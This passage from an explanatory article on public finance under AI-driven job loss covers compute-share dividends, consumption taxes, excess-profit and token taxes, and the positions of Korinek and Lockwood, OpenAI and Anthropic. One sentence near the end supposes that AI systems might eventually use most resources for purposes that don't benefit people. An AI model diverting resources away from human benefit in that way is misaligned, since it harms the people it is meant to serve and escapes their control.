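Altman suggested the third approach on a podcast in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate. In Restrepo's model, where nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing, equal shares of it would make incomes nearly equal. A small share would do much less for an unemployed payroll clerk today. She would have to sell it to pay rent, and if the price of computing dropped by 90%, an allowance worth $50 a month would sell for $5.

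Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public finance in the age of AI* that shared ownership works as insurance. If AI transforms the economy, the shares pay well just as workers lose income. If AI stalls, the shares pay little, but fewer people need the money. However, AI could replace many workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to the firms that use AI and to their customers, and a fund that held only AI shares would pay little when people needed it most. OpenAI's broader fund would be safer in that case.

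### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments also need another source of revenue if the labour share keeps falling. A government that takes 25% of all wages collects 15% of national income when the labour share is 60%, but only 7.5% when it is 30%. It would have to double the tax rate to 50% to collect the same share of national income as before.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting toward taxes on consumption. With a 25% sales tax, someone who spends $125 gets $100 worth of goods, so the tax takes 20% of her spending, whether the money came from wages, profits or old savings. An equal payment to everyone would make the system progressive overall. But rich people who save most of their income can put off paying the tax for decades.

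The researchers are warier of taxing all capital income, which they say discourages investment. OpenAI's April paper proposes higher taxes on corporate income and raising more tax revenue from capital, according to Angelo (2026). Economists also disagree. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, for example, recommend taxing capital income, including the ordinary return on investment.

In theory, a tax on *excess profits* doesn't discourage investment. Suppose investors will put $100 billion into data centres only if they expect to earn at least $8 billion a year. If the data centres earn $20 billion a year, the government can take half of the extra $12 billion and the investment is still worthwhile. In practice, high profits may be a reward for risk. If nine similar projects failed, taxing the tenth's profits without compensating investors in the other nine would discourage future investment.

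A one-time tax on existing capital, such as Sanders's 50% tax, doesn't discourage investment if nobody expected it and nobody expects another. Korinek and Lockwood still consider such taxes impractical, partly because a government can't convincingly promise never to repeat them.

Some members of Congress want to tax AI use directly. A House bill sponsored by Representative Greg Casar would tax AI companies on tokens or revenue to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Korinek and Lockwood would tax only the tokens that consumers buy, because a tax on business use would make production less efficient. Their tax would exempt nearly all the AI use that employers require. If consumers spent $20 billion a year on AI, a 20% tax would raise $4 billion, or about $15 per adult.

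A tax on business tokens would at least make pointless queries more expensive for employers that set usage targets. Korinek has also argued, with Joseph Stiglitz, that taxing technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile when it is hard to compensate the workers afterwards. But a token tax would fall equally on AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more productive.

If AI systems eventually used most resources for purposes that don't benefit people, taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough revenue. For that distant case, Korinek and Lockwood propose an annual tax on the AI systems' capital. In their simple model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%.

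AI companies have a financial interest in which of these taxes governments choose. A levy on tokens would fall directly on their sales, while a general consumption tax would spread the cost across the economy. Anthropic lists both, along with higher capital gains tax, as possible sources of revenue in an extreme scenario, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its proposals "early and exploratory". The Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the paper.
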